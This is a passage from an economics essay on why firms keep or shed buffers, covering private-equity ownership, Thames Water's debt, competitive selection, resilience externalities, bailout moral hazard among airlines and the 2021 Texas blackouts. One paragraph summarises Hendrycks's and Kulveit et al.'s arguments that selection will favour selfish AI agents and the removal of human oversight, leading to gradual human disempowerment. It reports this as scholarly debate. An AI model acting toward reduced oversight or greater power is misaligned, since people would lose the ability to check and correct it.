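The comparison companies had similar debts, so the main result is more about who owns an indebted company than about whether debt is safe. Bernstein and colleagues found much the same result when they dropped debt from the matching. The crisis was also a shortage of credit, the kind of shock an owner's cash can best absorb. Cash would be less useful to a nursing home that needed trained staff the same week.

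An owner can also decide not to help. When the indebted company in the table has its bad year, its owners can protect a stake of 30 by adding 1.6. After the disaster, the company has assets of 20 and owes 70. The first 50 of any new money would only cover the lenders' loss, so the owners have little reason to provide it. Their reserves are therefore more dependable in a moderate shock than in a disaster.

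### Thames Water

Thames Water, Britain's largest water company, supplies 16 million customers in and around London. A group of investors led by the Australian bank Macquarie owned it from 2006 to 2017. Its debt roughly tripled in those years, to more than £10 billion, while it paid out over £2 billion in dividends. In 2025, the water regulator, Ofwat, fined the company £104.5 million for failures in handling wastewater and another £18.2 million for breaking rules on dividends.

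Thames Water's debt kept growing, reaching £19.81 billion at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Thames Water Debt Reaches £19.81 Billion as Ofwat Reviews Rescue Plan* (2026), and profit before tax for the half-year fell from £414 million to £156 million. At 5% interest, this debt would cost about £1 billion a year, which the company could otherwise spend on repairs and spare capacity.

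In June 2023, Thames Water's managers asked its shareholders for £1 billion. MyFinanceReporter's *Thames Water Creditors Propose Enhanced £1 Billion Rescue Package* (2025) reports that the shareholders agreed to provide £750 million, then refused to pay in March 2024. They said the regulator's conditions made the company's business plan "uninvestable."

That defense has some force. Ofwat limits what the company can charge and fines it for poor service, and shareholders have no duty to invest at a loss. Macquarie had also sold its stake by then. The defense explains why the owners would not add money in 2024, but not why the company had so little room to borrow. With half the debt, it could probably have raised £750 million from lenders. Much of any new money from the shareholders might also have gone to protect lenders, as it would have for the owners in the example after the disaster.

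Those lenders now want to take over. Reuters' *Thames Water's creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid* (2026) describes their offer to invest £3.5 billion as owners and write off £6.4 billion, about 40% of the main class of debt. They would also offer more than £6.5 billion in new loans. If Thames Water drew all of that without repaying older loans, it would again owe nearly £20 billion, though its owners would have more of their own money at risk.

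The lenders' plan for Thames Water includes a £1.47 billion reserve for possible performance fines, according to EconoTimes' *Lenders Propose £10 Billion Package to Avert Thames Water Nationalization* (2026). The reserve would protect the company's finances but would not fund sewer repairs. In 2025, the lenders had also asked for easier environmental and performance targets, which would have shifted some of the burden to customers and rivers.

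The board has recommended the plan, but Ofwat had not decided by 2 December (Wraight (2026), in *Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat*). Lenders have also agreed to move debts due in 2027 to March 2028, subject to a court hearing on 13 January (Wraight (2026), in *Thames Water signs support deal with creditors holding over £12bn*). The alternative is temporary nationalization, and the prospect of a public rescue can affect how much risk owners take.

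### Making owners bear more of the loss

Some legal scholars want to change bankruptcy and corporate law so that owners have more reason to keep buffers, for example by favoring lenders over owners in bankruptcy. Viral Acharya and coauthors compared countries and found that companies do more to reduce risk where lenders have stronger rights. Radhakrishnan Gopalan and coauthors found that companies take more risk after one of their directors has been through a quick, cheap bankruptcy at another firm.

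This reform would help only where owners keep something after a bankruptcy. The owners in the example already lose their whole stake of 30, so stronger rights for lenders would not change their decision. Acharya's team also considered some of the extra caution wasteful, because companies gave up productive investments.

A related proposal is that courts break up bankrupt companies more slowly, because customers and suppliers need time to find replacements. This could keep a factory or clinic open after its owners fail, but it would give owners a reason to hold more slack beforehand only if they still lost their stake.

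Other proposals would make owners or managers liable for more. The legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argue that shareholders should pay, in proportion to their holdings, for harm to outsiders that the company cannot cover. Suppose the disaster in the example also does 100 of harm to patients or neighbors. The indebted company would have nothing left to compensate them once its lenders had taken the remaining assets. If its owners had to pay instead, dropping the buffer would cost them an average of 2.6 a year, so they would spend the 1 to keep it.

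Companies could instead be required to buy insurance against such harm, with premiums that rise when they cut their buffers. Aneil Kovvali proposes making directors and officers personally liable if their decisions leave an essential business unable to operate in a crisis. A fairly small penalty might deter them, since they would pay it themselves.

But essential companies also need investors. Thames Water is seeking £3.5 billion from new owners, and unlimited liability for the failures of its old pipes would probably drive them away. Liability that began only after a period of repairs might deter fewer of them, but it would protect the public less during that period.

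### The same building under a new owner

When a nursing home changes owners, its building and the kind of care it provides stay much the same, so new technology is unlikely to explain a subsequent fall in staffing. Such a fall fits the view that finance determines which objectives firms adopt, but a buyout can also bring better planning. Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that private-equity firms manage companies better than other owners do, and they found that staffing fell most under funds specializing in health care. Those funds presumably know where to find savings, much as the utility's improved program found three old transformers to sell.

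The effect of a buyout also depends on how nursing homes are paid and how much competition they face. Medicare pays homes a daily rate that does not depend on the quality of care, and after buyouts, quality ratings fell only at homes that got an above-average share of their revenue from Medicare. Gupta and colleagues also cite a study by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, which found that buyouts reduced nurse staffing where a few homes dominated the local market but increased it where homes faced more competition. Private-equity owners seem to respond more strongly than other owners to financial incentives, and in some markets those incentives favor employing enough nurses.

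## Do competitive markets drive out firms that keep slack?

Managers may choose a lean objective because of a bonus, a loan or an earnings forecast, but an older argument in economics holds that their reasons may hardly matter. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, pointed out that firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever their managers intended. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. If only one road has gas stations, an observer can predict that everyone still driving will be on that road.

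The same could happen with slack. Some factory owners might keep spare machines out of caution, while others never thought of buying any. If the machines cost money and rarely earn any, the owners without them can charge less. The others then lose customers until they copy their rivals or close, and the industry becomes lean without anyone deciding that it should.

Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953, quoted in Blume and Easley's *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), that natural selection among firms helps justify assuming that they maximize profit. Alchian had argued more carefully that a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals to survive, just as somebody wins a race even if all the runners loaf. Slack could therefore persist throughout an industry for a long time, until one firm finds a way to do without it.

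Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the argument to AI, mainly to predict that the most successful AI agents will be selfish. Selection requires things that differ from one another, resemble earlier versions and spread at different rates. Planning software could meet these conditions, since firms can give it different objectives, copy settings that seem to work and grow at different speeds. In Hendrycks's fictional scenario, people at first check the AI's output carefully, but firms drop the checks after months or years without needing to correct anything, and firms that resist this trend lose to their competitors. The people doing the checks are a buffer that looks unnecessary when nothing has gone wrong for a while, like a spare transformer after 30 years without a storm.

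Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, likewise expect firms with strict human oversight to become uncompetitive, and expect firms to hand decisions over to AI, including those about supply chains. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse, and leaves out conflict and organized resistance. For instance, voters angry about a blackout might demand a law requiring reserves, which would bind every competitor at once. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would coordinate to stop the process, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both policy and public opinion. Both sides describe forces that plausibly exist, but we can't tell which would be stronger without measuring them.

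### A lean firm and a buffered firm

Suppose two firms start at the same size. In an ordinary year, the lean firm grows by 5% and the buffered firm by 4%. Each year has a 2% chance of a shock that hits both firms. In a shock year, the lean firm shrinks by 60% and the buffered firm by 10%.

| | Lean firm | Buffered firm |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in an ordinary year | 5% | 4% |
| Loss in a shock year | 60% | 10% |
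| Years needed to regain its old size | 19 | 3 |
| Simple average growth | 3.70% | 3.72% |
| Average log growth | 2.9% | 3.6% |

The simple averages are almost equal, but they don't reflect how hard it is to recover from a large loss. A firm that loses 60% of its size has to grow by 150% to recover. Averaging the logarithms of growth takes this into account. The average is 0.98 × ln 1.05 + 0.02 × ln 0.4, or 2.9%, for the lean firm and 0.98 × ln 1.04 + 0.02 × ln 0.9, or 3.6%, for the buffered firm. These are the rates at which the firms tend to grow over very long periods, so the buffered firm will almost certainly be larger eventually.

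That may take a long time, though. There is an even chance that 34 years will pass without a shock, which would leave the lean firm 38% larger than its rival. If a shock came the following year, the lean firm would then be about 38% smaller than its rival. Even after a century, the lean firm has a 40% chance of being ahead, because by then a single shock is not enough to wipe out its lead.

For most of that time, anyone choosing a firm to copy or invest in would probably have picked the lean one. Alchian warned that long success can be luck, and that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome and lucky. If a hundred lean firms were separately exposed to shocks of this kind, about 50 would go 34 years without one. Those 50 would be the largest firms in the industry, and their methods would look excellent.

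If the yearly chance of a shock were below about 1.2%, the lean firm would have the higher long-run log growth too. A government rescue after the shock could have the same effect.

In this example the market does not drive out the buffered firm, which keeps growing at 4% in ordinary years. To drive it out, competition has to push the price below the firm's costs. Suppose a product costs the lean firm 100 to make and the buffered firm 101 because of its buffer, and the price falls to 100. The buffered firm now loses 1 on each unit. If it has savings of 20 for every unit it makes in a year, it can last 20 years, and there is a two-thirds chance that no shock will come in that time.

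### Profits from a shortage

The buffered firm could survive if it earned enough when the shock came. If the buffer costs 1 per unit each year and the shock has a 2% chance of happening each year, the firm needs to earn an extra 50 per unit in the year of the shock. The price would have to rise by half for that year. Such increases do happen, as when average shipping rates across the Pacific rose fivefold in the first two years of the pandemic. But laws against price gouging may forbid them, and a firm may not want to anger its customers.

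The fewer firms that keep slack, the worse the shortage will be and the more each of them can charge. Selection may therefore stop before it removes all the slack in an industry. Blume and Easley point out more generally that one kind of firm's profitability depends on how much of the market the other kinds have. In their model, this can even let inefficient firms drive out efficient ones.

They also describe a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner that counts against Friedman. Managers who maximize the expected value of the owners' dividends will keep cash only up to some ceiling and pay out the rest, so a long enough run of losses can always bankrupt the firm. A different policy gives the firm the best chance of long-term survival. Given enough time, selection could therefore favor firms that hold more cash than their owners would like.

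Markets have driven out both firms with too much capacity and firms with too little protection. Capponi, Du and Stiglitz (2024), in *Are Supply Networks Efficiently Resilient?*, mention a case of each. Hanjin Shipping, one of the world's ten largest container carriers, went bankrupt in 2016 after weak demand and fast-growing global capacity kept freight rates low. In 2021 and 2022, more than 30 British energy companies failed when wholesale gas prices jumped, because they had not done enough to fix their prices in advance, which would have given them a financial buffer.

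### The resilience externality and business stealing

A market can keep some slack and still have the wrong amount. A firm's reliability benefits others in ways that earn the firm nothing, and this resilience externality leads firms to hold too little slack. The business-stealing externality has the opposite effect. A firm that stays open in a crisis takes some of its sales from rivals that are also open, and it counts those sales as a gain although society gains nothing from them.

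Suppose a storm is certain to cut the power to a town's two bakeries. One bakery with a generator could make enough bread for everyone. The bread would be worth 100 to the town, of which the bakery would earn 60 and its customers would keep 40. If both bakeries had generators, they would split the 60 and the town would get the same amount of bread.

| Cost of a generator | Generators the bakeries buy | Best number for the town |
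|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1 |
| 40 | 1 | 1 |
| 80 | 0 | 1 |

When a generator costs 80, neither bakery buys one, because 40 of the benefit would go to customers. When it costs 20, the second bakery buys one to earn 30, all of it taken from the first. So the bakeries can have too much protection or too little, depending on the generator's cost.

In long supply chains, one firm's slack can greatly benefit others. Christoph Boehm and coauthors studied the US affiliates of Japanese firms after the 2011 earthquake. The affiliates could find almost no substitutes for their Japanese parts, and their output fell nearly one for one with their imports. Vasco Carvalho and coauthors found that the harm reached the customers of the damaged firms' customers, whose sales growth fell by 2.8 percentage points. A parts maker has no contract with these distant firms, so it can't charge them for being reliable.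 These studies measure how far the damage spread, but they don't show how much protection would have been worth buying.

### Suppliers that gain from shortages

Suppliers may also hold too little capacity because a shortage lets them raise their prices. Capponi and colleagues model this with a few suppliers at points around a circle and the manufacturers that buy from them spread along it. Parts from a more distant supplier suit a manufacturer less well, so each supplier competes mainly with its two neighbors. Suppliers have to install capacity before they know demand, and later they can add labor but not capacity. Manufacturers can order parts in advance at an agreed price or buy them later on the spot market.

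Suppose a supplier's output is the square root of labor times capacity. The table shows the labor it needs at two levels of demand.

| Capacity | Labor to make 100 parts | Labor to make 120 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 144 |
| 120 | 83 | 120 |

If the two levels of demand are equally likely, the larger plant saves about 20 units of labor on average. If a unit of labor costs 1 and the extra capacity costs 18, the larger plant is worth building. But competition forces the supplier to pass on some of the saving in lower prices. If it passes on a quarter, it keeps about 15, which is less than the extra capacity costs, so it builds the smaller plant.

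A supplier that builds too little is also partly protected, because when demand is high and its costs rise, it can charge more to manufacturers, who have few good alternatives. Suppliers foresee this, so in the model they always build less than a planner with the same information and technology would. Even the planner wouldn't build enough for every contingency, because that would cost too much.

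This result holds without disasters or risk aversion, and even when suppliers can always meet demand at some price. In an extension that adds rare, large shocks, suppliers stop competing during a shock, and each manufacturer receives only one credible offer.

In the model, suppliers hold too little spare capacity because competition is too weak, whereas Schneier thinks competition strips it out. The shortfall shrinks as the number of suppliers grows or their parts become more interchangeable. The nursing-home buyouts fit the model better, since they cut nurse staffing only where competition was weak. Both views could still be right about different markets, depending on whether customers can recognize reliability and are willing to pay for it. Capponi and colleagues suggest subsidizing capacity and encouraging manufacturers to order in advance, which would assure suppliers of recovering their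 costs. They don't estimate how much capacity real markets lack.

### When firms may hold too much

In *Supply Chain Resilience*, Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier (2023) find that firms may also invest too much. Each firm in their model makes its own version of a consumer product from one critical input. It can buy the input at home, buy it more cheaply from a riskier foreign supplier, or pay extra to set up more than one supplier. Backup suppliers keep the firm open more often, which benefits its customers. But some of the firm's profit, like the second bakery's, comes at the expense of rivals that are also open.

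The balance depends on the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is the same at every price, as economists often assume, the two externalities exactly cancel. But for many consumer goods, the elasticity rises with the price. Business stealing then generally outweighs the benefit to customers, and the best policy includes a tax on backup suppliers. Roughly, this is because few customers would have paid much more than they do, so customers lose little when the product is missing.

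This conclusion assumes that the government also subsidizes consumption to make up for firms charging more than their costs. If it can't, the best policy with a constant elasticity is to subsidize backup suppliers. With a rising elasticity, the best policy depends on the costs and risks in each country. The argument seems more convincing for dishwashers, whose buyers can choose another brand, than for electricity in a winter storm, when people might pay many times the usual price.

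*Resilience in Vertical Supply Chains* (Grossman, Helpman and Sabal, 2023), which is easy to confuse with Grossman and Helpman's other paper from that year, mostly reaches the opposite conclusion. It studies chains with many stages, where each firm can pay to reduce its own risk of breaking down. A supplier bears the whole cost of this protection but keeps only part of the joint gain after bargaining with its customers over the price, so it tends to invest too little.

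They derive a simple formula for the best policy. In every stage of the chain except the last, the share of the cost of resilience that a firm should pay equals its share of the joint gain divided by the share of the price that its customers pay after any subsidy. Sales at the start of the chain need no subsidy, so a firm there that keeps 60% of the gain should pay 60% of the cost, and the government should pay the other 40%. Later in the chain, the government also subsidizes sales to offset high markups. If a firm there keeps 80% of the gain and its customers pay 75% of the price, the firm should pay 107% of the cost, which amounts to a tax of about 7% on resilience.

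Overinvestment of this kind comes from the sales subsidy, which raises the profit from staying open above its value to society. Governments rarely subsidize ordinary sales between firms for this purpose. Without the subsidy, firms in the model can still overinvest somewhat, mostly toward the end of the chain, because high markups hold down wages and make resilience cheaper.

Legal scholars who have compared the two externalities judge that firms usually invest too little in resilience. Their support is mostly indirect. Inventors receive only a small share of the value of their inventions, and resilience similarly benefits many people who don't pay for it. Limits on crisis prices, they add, also reduce what a firm can earn by staying open when its rivals close. They expect the problem to be worst for products that many industries depend on and in markets where competition is weak. They admit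 that no good estimate of the size of the resilience externality exists, so their judgment is a reasonable guess about most markets but not a reliable basis for conclusions about a particular one.

### Buyers who pay for reliability

Reliable suppliers can survive if their customers pay them more, and some customers do. Julia Cajal-Grossi and coauthors studied companies that buy clothing from factories abroad, and found that those with long-term arrangements paid higher markups and were served more reliably than those buying on the spot market. The imports of companies with long-term arrangements also fell less steeply during the Covid pandemic. These companies may differ in other ways, but a factory with such customers can probably afford spare capacity that its rivals on the spot market can't.

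Juanma Castro-Vincenzi and coauthors found that Indian firms whose suppliers were at risk of flooding paid higher prices to buy from several suppliers in drier regions. Cisco, the network equipment maker, invested in backup suppliers and factories after Hurricane Katrina left it unable to keep up with $1 billion in new orders, concentrating on highly profitable products. When the tsunami struck Japan in 2011, Cisco identified more than 300 affected suppliers and 7,000 affected parts within 12 hours.

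Ordinary disruptions give buyers many chances to learn which suppliers are reliable. Grossman and colleagues cite McKinsey interviews in which experts said that a company suffers a disruption of one to two months every 3.7 years on average. Expected losses over a decade came to 42% of one year's pretax earnings, or about 4% of a year's earnings each year. Losses of that size justify paying somewhat more for a reliable supplier, but not paying for a very expensive buffer.

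A shock with a 2% chance of occurring each year is harder to learn about than a more frequent one. A buyer can look up which factories stand on a flood plain but may not know whether a supplier keeps spare machines or trained staff in reserve. Grossman and colleagues note in their paper on vertical supply chains that suppliers would have more reason to invest in resilience if customers could observe it before choosing a supplier.

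Even a well-informed buyer pays for a supplier's slack only to limit its own losses. During the chip shortage that began in the pandemic, used car prices in the US rose sharply. A carmaker might pay a chip supplier extra to protect its own sales, but it has no reason to pay more to protect used-car buyers.

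## Does the expectation of a bailout make thin buffers pay?

A supplier has less reason to keep slack, and its customers have less reason to pay for it, if the government is likely to step in when supplies fail. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss.

Suppose public aid caps the lean firm's loss in a shock at 20% of its size, down from 60%. The buffered firm loses only 10%, so it gets no aid.

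| | Lean firm without aid | Lean firm with aid | Buffered firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in a shock year | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Average log growth | 2.9% | 4.3% | 3.6% |

The lean firm now grows faster in the long run, although neither firm has changed its technology. If a shock came after 34 quiet years, the lean firm would be about 23% larger than its rival, instead of 38% smaller. With these numbers, even a 50% chance of a rescue is enough for the lean firm to grow slightly faster than its rival.

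Aid that makes up losses rewards thin buffers much more than aid that goes to every firm alike. Capping the loss at 20% takes aid worth 40% of the firm's size. If the government paid both firms that much regardless of their losses, they would grow at almost the same rate, 4.3% for the lean firm and 4.4% for the buffered one.

### Failing together

Governments are more likely to rescue an industry than a single firm. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) models how this affects firms' choices. Banks in the model can hold cash for a crisis or count on the central bank to cut interest rates. A cut helps the banks in trouble but distorts borrowing across the whole economy. Much of that distortion is the same however many banks need help, so the central bank cuts rates only if enough banks need it.

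The same logic applies to ten manufacturers facing a shock that has a 2% chance of happening each year. A buffer costs 1 a year and prevents any loss. Without one, a firm loses 100 in the shock, or 20 if it receives aid of 80. A rescue costs the public a fixed 250 on top of the aid, and each firm saved is worth 50 to the public after subtracting its aid. The government therefore rescues firms only if more than five are failing.

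| Other firms without a buffer | Would the government rescue this firm? | Average yearly loss without a buffer | Yearly cost of a buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | No | 2 | 1 |
| 5 to 9 | Yes | 0.4 | 1 |

Whether all ten firms have buffers or none do, no firm gains by being the only one to change. Ten buffers would cost 10 a year in total. Without them, the firms lose an average of 4 a year and the public pays 21.

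Farhi and Tirole find the same two outcomes. If banks expect the central bank not to rescue them, they hold enough cash to survive a crisis, so they never need a rescue. If they expect a rescue, they hold no cash, and rescuing them becomes the central bank's best option when the crisis comes. The central bank would do better to promise never to help, but it would be tempted to break that promise. Banks can even hold less cash when they expect a more severe crisis, because a rescue is then more likely.

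When banks in Farhi and Tirole's model can choose which events would hurt them, they choose the same ones. By this reasoning, a factory might choose the flood-prone supplier its rivals use over an equally cheap one elsewhere, because a flood would then stop the whole industry and could prompt a bailout. Splitting large banks into small ones doesn't help in the model, because the problem is how many fail at once. Farhi and Tirole instead recommend requiring banks to hold cash.

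In earlier work by Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer, banks also have a reason to take different risks, because a bank that survives when another fails can profit by buying it. Banks share the same risks only if a joint rescue would be worth more to them than the purchase. Acharya and Yorulmazer also found that subsidizing healthy banks to take over failed ones works about as well in a crisis as rescuing the failed ones, and encourages banks to take different risks beforehand.

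### US airlines before the pandemic

Critics say US airlines behaved much like the manufacturers without buffers. AviationPros' *American Airlines Spent $12 Billion on Stock Buybacks During Flush Times* reported that the biggest carriers had spent 96% of their free cash flow (roughly the cash left after running costs and investment) on buying back their own shares. In March 2020, the airlines asked Congress for $58 billion.

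In *The COVID-19 Bailouts*, Meier and Smith (2021) compared airlines' earlier dividends and net buybacks with the grants the airlines received in the first round of payroll aid.

| Airline | Paid to shareholders, 2015 to 2019 | First-round grant |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | $13.6 billion | $3.8 billion |
| American | $13.0 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Southwest | $9.8 billion | $2.3 billion |
| United | $8.5 billion | $3.5 billion |

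Together these four paid out about three times as much as they received in that round, though they received more in later rounds. But SkyWest, a regional carrier, had paid out less than its grant.

The airlines still had cash after the payouts. According to Cranky Flier's *Despite What You May Read, Airlines Have Not Been Run Recklessly*, a post on an airline industry blog, American held $1.4 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2001, enough to cover about 25 days of operating expenses, and $5.2 billion in the third quarter of 2019, enough for 42 days. By 18 March 2020, American had $8.4 billion available, including money it could borrow.

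### The aid and its terms

In April 2020, US airlines carried 3 million passengers, 96% fewer than a year earlier, according to GAO. Congress set up a Payroll Support Program, which distributed $59 billion to airlines and their contractors over three rounds. The first round covered six months of payroll (Congressional Budget Office, 2026). A separate program offered passenger airlines $25 billion in loans and guarantees (Fortune, 2020).

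In return for the first round of aid, airlines could not make involuntary layoffs or cut staff pay until the end of September 2020. 24/7 Wall St. (2020) reported that the terms also restricted buybacks and dividends until September 2021 and executive pay until March 2022. Large carriers had to take up to 30% of the money as low-interest loans. American, for example, got $4.1 billion as a grant and $1.7 billion as a loan.

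Large carriers also gave the Treasury warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Meier and Smith calculate that the warrants covered shares worth less than 3% of the first-round aid to passenger airlines. Munis (2026) reports in *As Spirit Airlines looks for a lifeline, Frontier and Avelo are asking* that the government later sold its airline warrants for a little over $550 million. That is about 1% of the $54 billion that Munis says airlines received in grants and loans. Existing shareholders therefore kept nearly all of any recovery.

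The airlines came out of 2020 with more cash and much more debt. They sold bonds and shares and mortgaged planes and frequent-flyer programs, adding about $40 billion in long-term debt, according to TravelPulse's *US Airlines Are Hurting, But They Still Have Plenty of Cash*. The cash could keep an airline flying through another bad winter, but the interest on the debt would leave less money for buffers later.

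### Could a sensible reserve have covered a pandemic?

The law professor Tim Wu accused the airlines of saving nothing for a predictable event. Cranky Flier replies that no earlier pandemic had done nearly this much damage to air travel. Delta was losing $60 million a day, so a year without revenue would have required a reserve of more than $20 billion. Shareholders would have seen that much idle cash as bad management, and a buyer could have taken over the airline with borrowed money and used the cash to help pay for the takeover. Cranky Flier thinks the airlines could have survived another shock like the attacks of September 2001 without help.

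This is a good argument against holding a full year's reserve, but a smaller reserve would still have helped. The $13.6 billion that Delta paid its shareholders would have covered losses of $60 million a day for more than seven months, longer than the first round of payroll aid was meant to last.

It is less clear whether Delta's shareholders should have wanted such a reserve. Suppose each dollar held in cash earns 3 cents a year less than it would elsewhere, and the chance of a crisis is 2% a year. To be worth holding, each dollar would have to prevent $1.50 of losses in the crisis. That is possible if the alternative is bankruptcy or selling planes when few buyers want them, but much less likely if the government will pay the wages. So expecting aid could change the decision, but some airlines might sensibly decide against a large reserve even if they expected no help.

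### Did airlines count on aid beforehand?

The events of 2020 are strong evidence that the government will rescue airlines in a pandemic, but weak evidence that airlines had thinned their buffers because they expected a rescue. Meier and Smith say the bailouts may encourage risk-taking but acknowledge that they can't establish causality.

Firms also buy back shares for reasons other than an expected bailout. Apple reduced its shares outstanding from 5.9 billion to 4.5 billion in the five years to 2019, presumably without expecting one. In any industry, executives whose pay depended on the share price had a reason to favor buybacks. VoxEU adds that buybacks suit airlines because their spare cash may be temporary and they have few opportunities to spend it on research or acquisitions. But the possibility that good years won't last also gives airlines more reason to save.

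American's cash is some evidence against the moral hazard explanation. Congress gave airlines grants and loan guarantees after the 2001 attacks. If that rescue had led American to rely on public help, the ratio of its cash to its expenses should have fallen, but it rose by about two-thirds. One airline isn't enough to rule out the explanation, and American might have saved even more if it had expected no help.

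A better test would compare similar firms after the chance of a rescue changed for only some of them. Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura came close with a study of banks in the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that the government approved for aid then made riskier loans and investments than banks it turned down. But the approved banks already knew they would get help, which is different from guessing years ahead whether a rescue will come. The airlines' cash in early 2021 isn't such a test either, because the terms of the aid still restricted buybacks.

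The design of the payroll program also weakens the charge that it rewarded thin buffers. By the end of 2020, the Treasury had approved payroll aid for 352 passenger airlines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Treasury and Federal Reserve Financial Assistance in Title IV*. The aid depended mainly on payroll, so an airline did not get a larger grant for having saved less. The program was closer to paying both firms in the example than to capping the lean firm's loss.

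### What owners give up in a rescue

A rescue might not reward thin buffers if owners lose enough in it. In the two-firm example, if the government took about 30% of the lean firm in return for its aid, the long-run growth of the original owners' stake would fall to the buffered firm's 3.6%. The 2020 warrants were far too small to do this.

The government wanted much more from Spirit, a budget airline, in 2026. According to Fox Business' *Budget airlines ask federal government for $2.5B in aid*, it considered lending Spirit $500 million in exchange for warrants equal to about 90% of the airline's equity. Owners who expected terms like these would have little reason to plan on a rescue. Managers might still welcome one if they kept their jobs.

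Rescued firms may also suffer from stigma if customers and lenders take the aid as a sign of weakness. The airlines seem to have had the opposite experience. GAO's *COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that, according to industry associations and credit rating agencies, federal aid increased confidence in aviation, which helped companies raise private money and rebuild their cash. Stigma is probably weaker when every competitor takes the money.

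### Losses that aid prevents

A rescue that encourages risk can still be worthwhile if it prevents enough damage. Meier and Smith cite a macroeconomic model by Vadim Elenev and coauthors in which the government's pandemic bailouts prevented a much deeper crisis. The Mercatus Center's critical account, *The 2020 Bailouts Left Airlines, the Economy, and the Federal Budget*, accepts that no major airline went bankrupt and that the first round limited disruption, but argues that the later rounds accomplished little.

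Meier and Smith ask why the airlines could not have gone through bankruptcy instead. By their count, the four largest had done so an average of 4.25 times since the 1980s. An airline can keep flying in bankruptcy while its shareholders and lenders take losses, which would give both more reason to want the airline to hold a reserve. But several large airlines looking for new lenders at the same time, with almost no passengers, would have had a much harder time than one airline in an ordinary year. Farhi and Tirole describe this situation, in which a rescue becomes hard to refuse because so many firms need it.

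### Spirit fails alone

Spirit's collapse in 2026 shows the danger of counting on a rescue. The airline was already in its second bankruptcy in two years when the war with Iran pushed jet fuel from less than $2.50 a gallon to $4.19 in late April. Its recovery plan had assumed $2.24. Spirit stopped flying on 2 May after failing to win key bondholders' support for the government's rescue proposal, according to Aviation Week's *Spirit Airlines Shuts Down After Rescue Talks Collapse*.

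Other budget airlines, including Frontier and Avelo, had jointly asked for $2.5 billion to cover their extra fuel costs. On the day Spirit closed, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said they didn't need the aid because they could still raise private money, according to the Miami Herald's *After Spirit collapse, Duffy says no need for US budget airline bailout* (2026). The major airlines' association objected that aid would punish carriers that had already made hard decisions to deal with higher costs. The budget airlines answered that the rise in fuel prices was an external shock and had nothing to do with poor discipline.

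Both sides have a point, since nobody at Frontier caused the war, but an airline can choose how much cash to hold against a rise in fuel prices. Although the government did make Spirit an offer, the outcome broadly fits Farhi and Tirole's model. The price rise hit every airline, but most could keep flying, so the government had less reason to pay.

### Intel and AI data centers

A firm that is important enough may expect a rescue even if it gets into trouble alone. In August 2025, the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, one of the few companies that can make advanced chips in the United States. In Farhi and Tirole's model, a rescue is more tempting when the banks are larger and more influential, and the same could be true of a chipmaker that the government considers vital to national security. But the government received shares for its money, and the purchase alone doesn't show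 that Intel has taken more risk.

The argument over AI infrastructure is closer to collective moral hazard. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could help finance it, then said that the company was not seeking one. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI. He reasoned that the country had at least five major companies developing frontier models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. That is a good reason not to rescue a single company, but it would be much weaker if all five had borrowed heavily on the same forecast of demand and that forecast proved wrong.

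## Why were Texas power plants unprepared for the cold of February 2021?

Moshe Vardi counts the Texas blackouts of February 2021 among the failures he traces to a preference for efficiency. During a long cold spell, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for about 90% of the state's demand, ran so short of power that it ordered blackouts for nearly three days. Some people lost power for up to four days in freezing weather. At least 210 people died, many from hypothermia or carbon monoxide poisoning, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an inquiry by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the grid. The inquiry cites estimates that the outages cost the Texas economy $80 to $130 billion.

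### What failed

Ice on wind turbines and cuts in gas deliveries began taking plants offline about a week before the blackouts. On the evening of 14 February, demand reached a winter record of 69,871 megawatts (MW). Plants then failed faster than operators could replace their output, and at 1:20 a.m. ERCOT ordered the first blackouts. At one point another 17,000 MW of plants were nine minutes from disconnecting automatically, which could have blacked out the whole grid. Operators prevented this by cutting off more customers. By the evening of 15 February, the blackouts had reached 20,000 MW.

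The University of Texas report *The Timeline and Events of the February 2021 Texas Electric Grid Blackouts* (King, Rhodes and colleagues, 2021) gives the capacity that was offline before and after the blackouts began.

| Fuel | Noon, 14 February (MW) | Noon, 15 February (MW) | Increase (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 12,000 | 25,000 | 13,000 |
| Wind | 14,600 | 18,300 | 3,700 |
| Coal | 1,500 | 4,500 | 3,000 |
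| Nuclear | 0 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Solar | 500 | 1,100 | 600 |

Plant owners attributed up to 30,000 MW of outages to the weather, up to 6,700 MW to a lack of fuel and up to 5,600 MW to equipment trouble, though these peaks came at different times. Across Texas and the neighboring grids, FERC and NERC attribute 44% of outages to freezing, 31% to fuel problems and 21% to mechanical or electrical faults. These faults also became more common as temperatures fell.

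After a cold spell caused blackouts in Texas in February 2011, federal investigators recommended that plant owners winterize their plants, for instance by insulating and heating exposed pipes and instruments. They repeated the advice after a 2018 storm and at yearly workshops. FERC's chairman, Rich Glick, said the 2011 recommendations "were not acted on", according to Daily Energy Insider's *FERC and NERC call for greater industry preparedness to prevent winter outages*. By 2021, 26 generating units in ERCOT still had no winterization plan.

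### How an energy-only market pays for preparation

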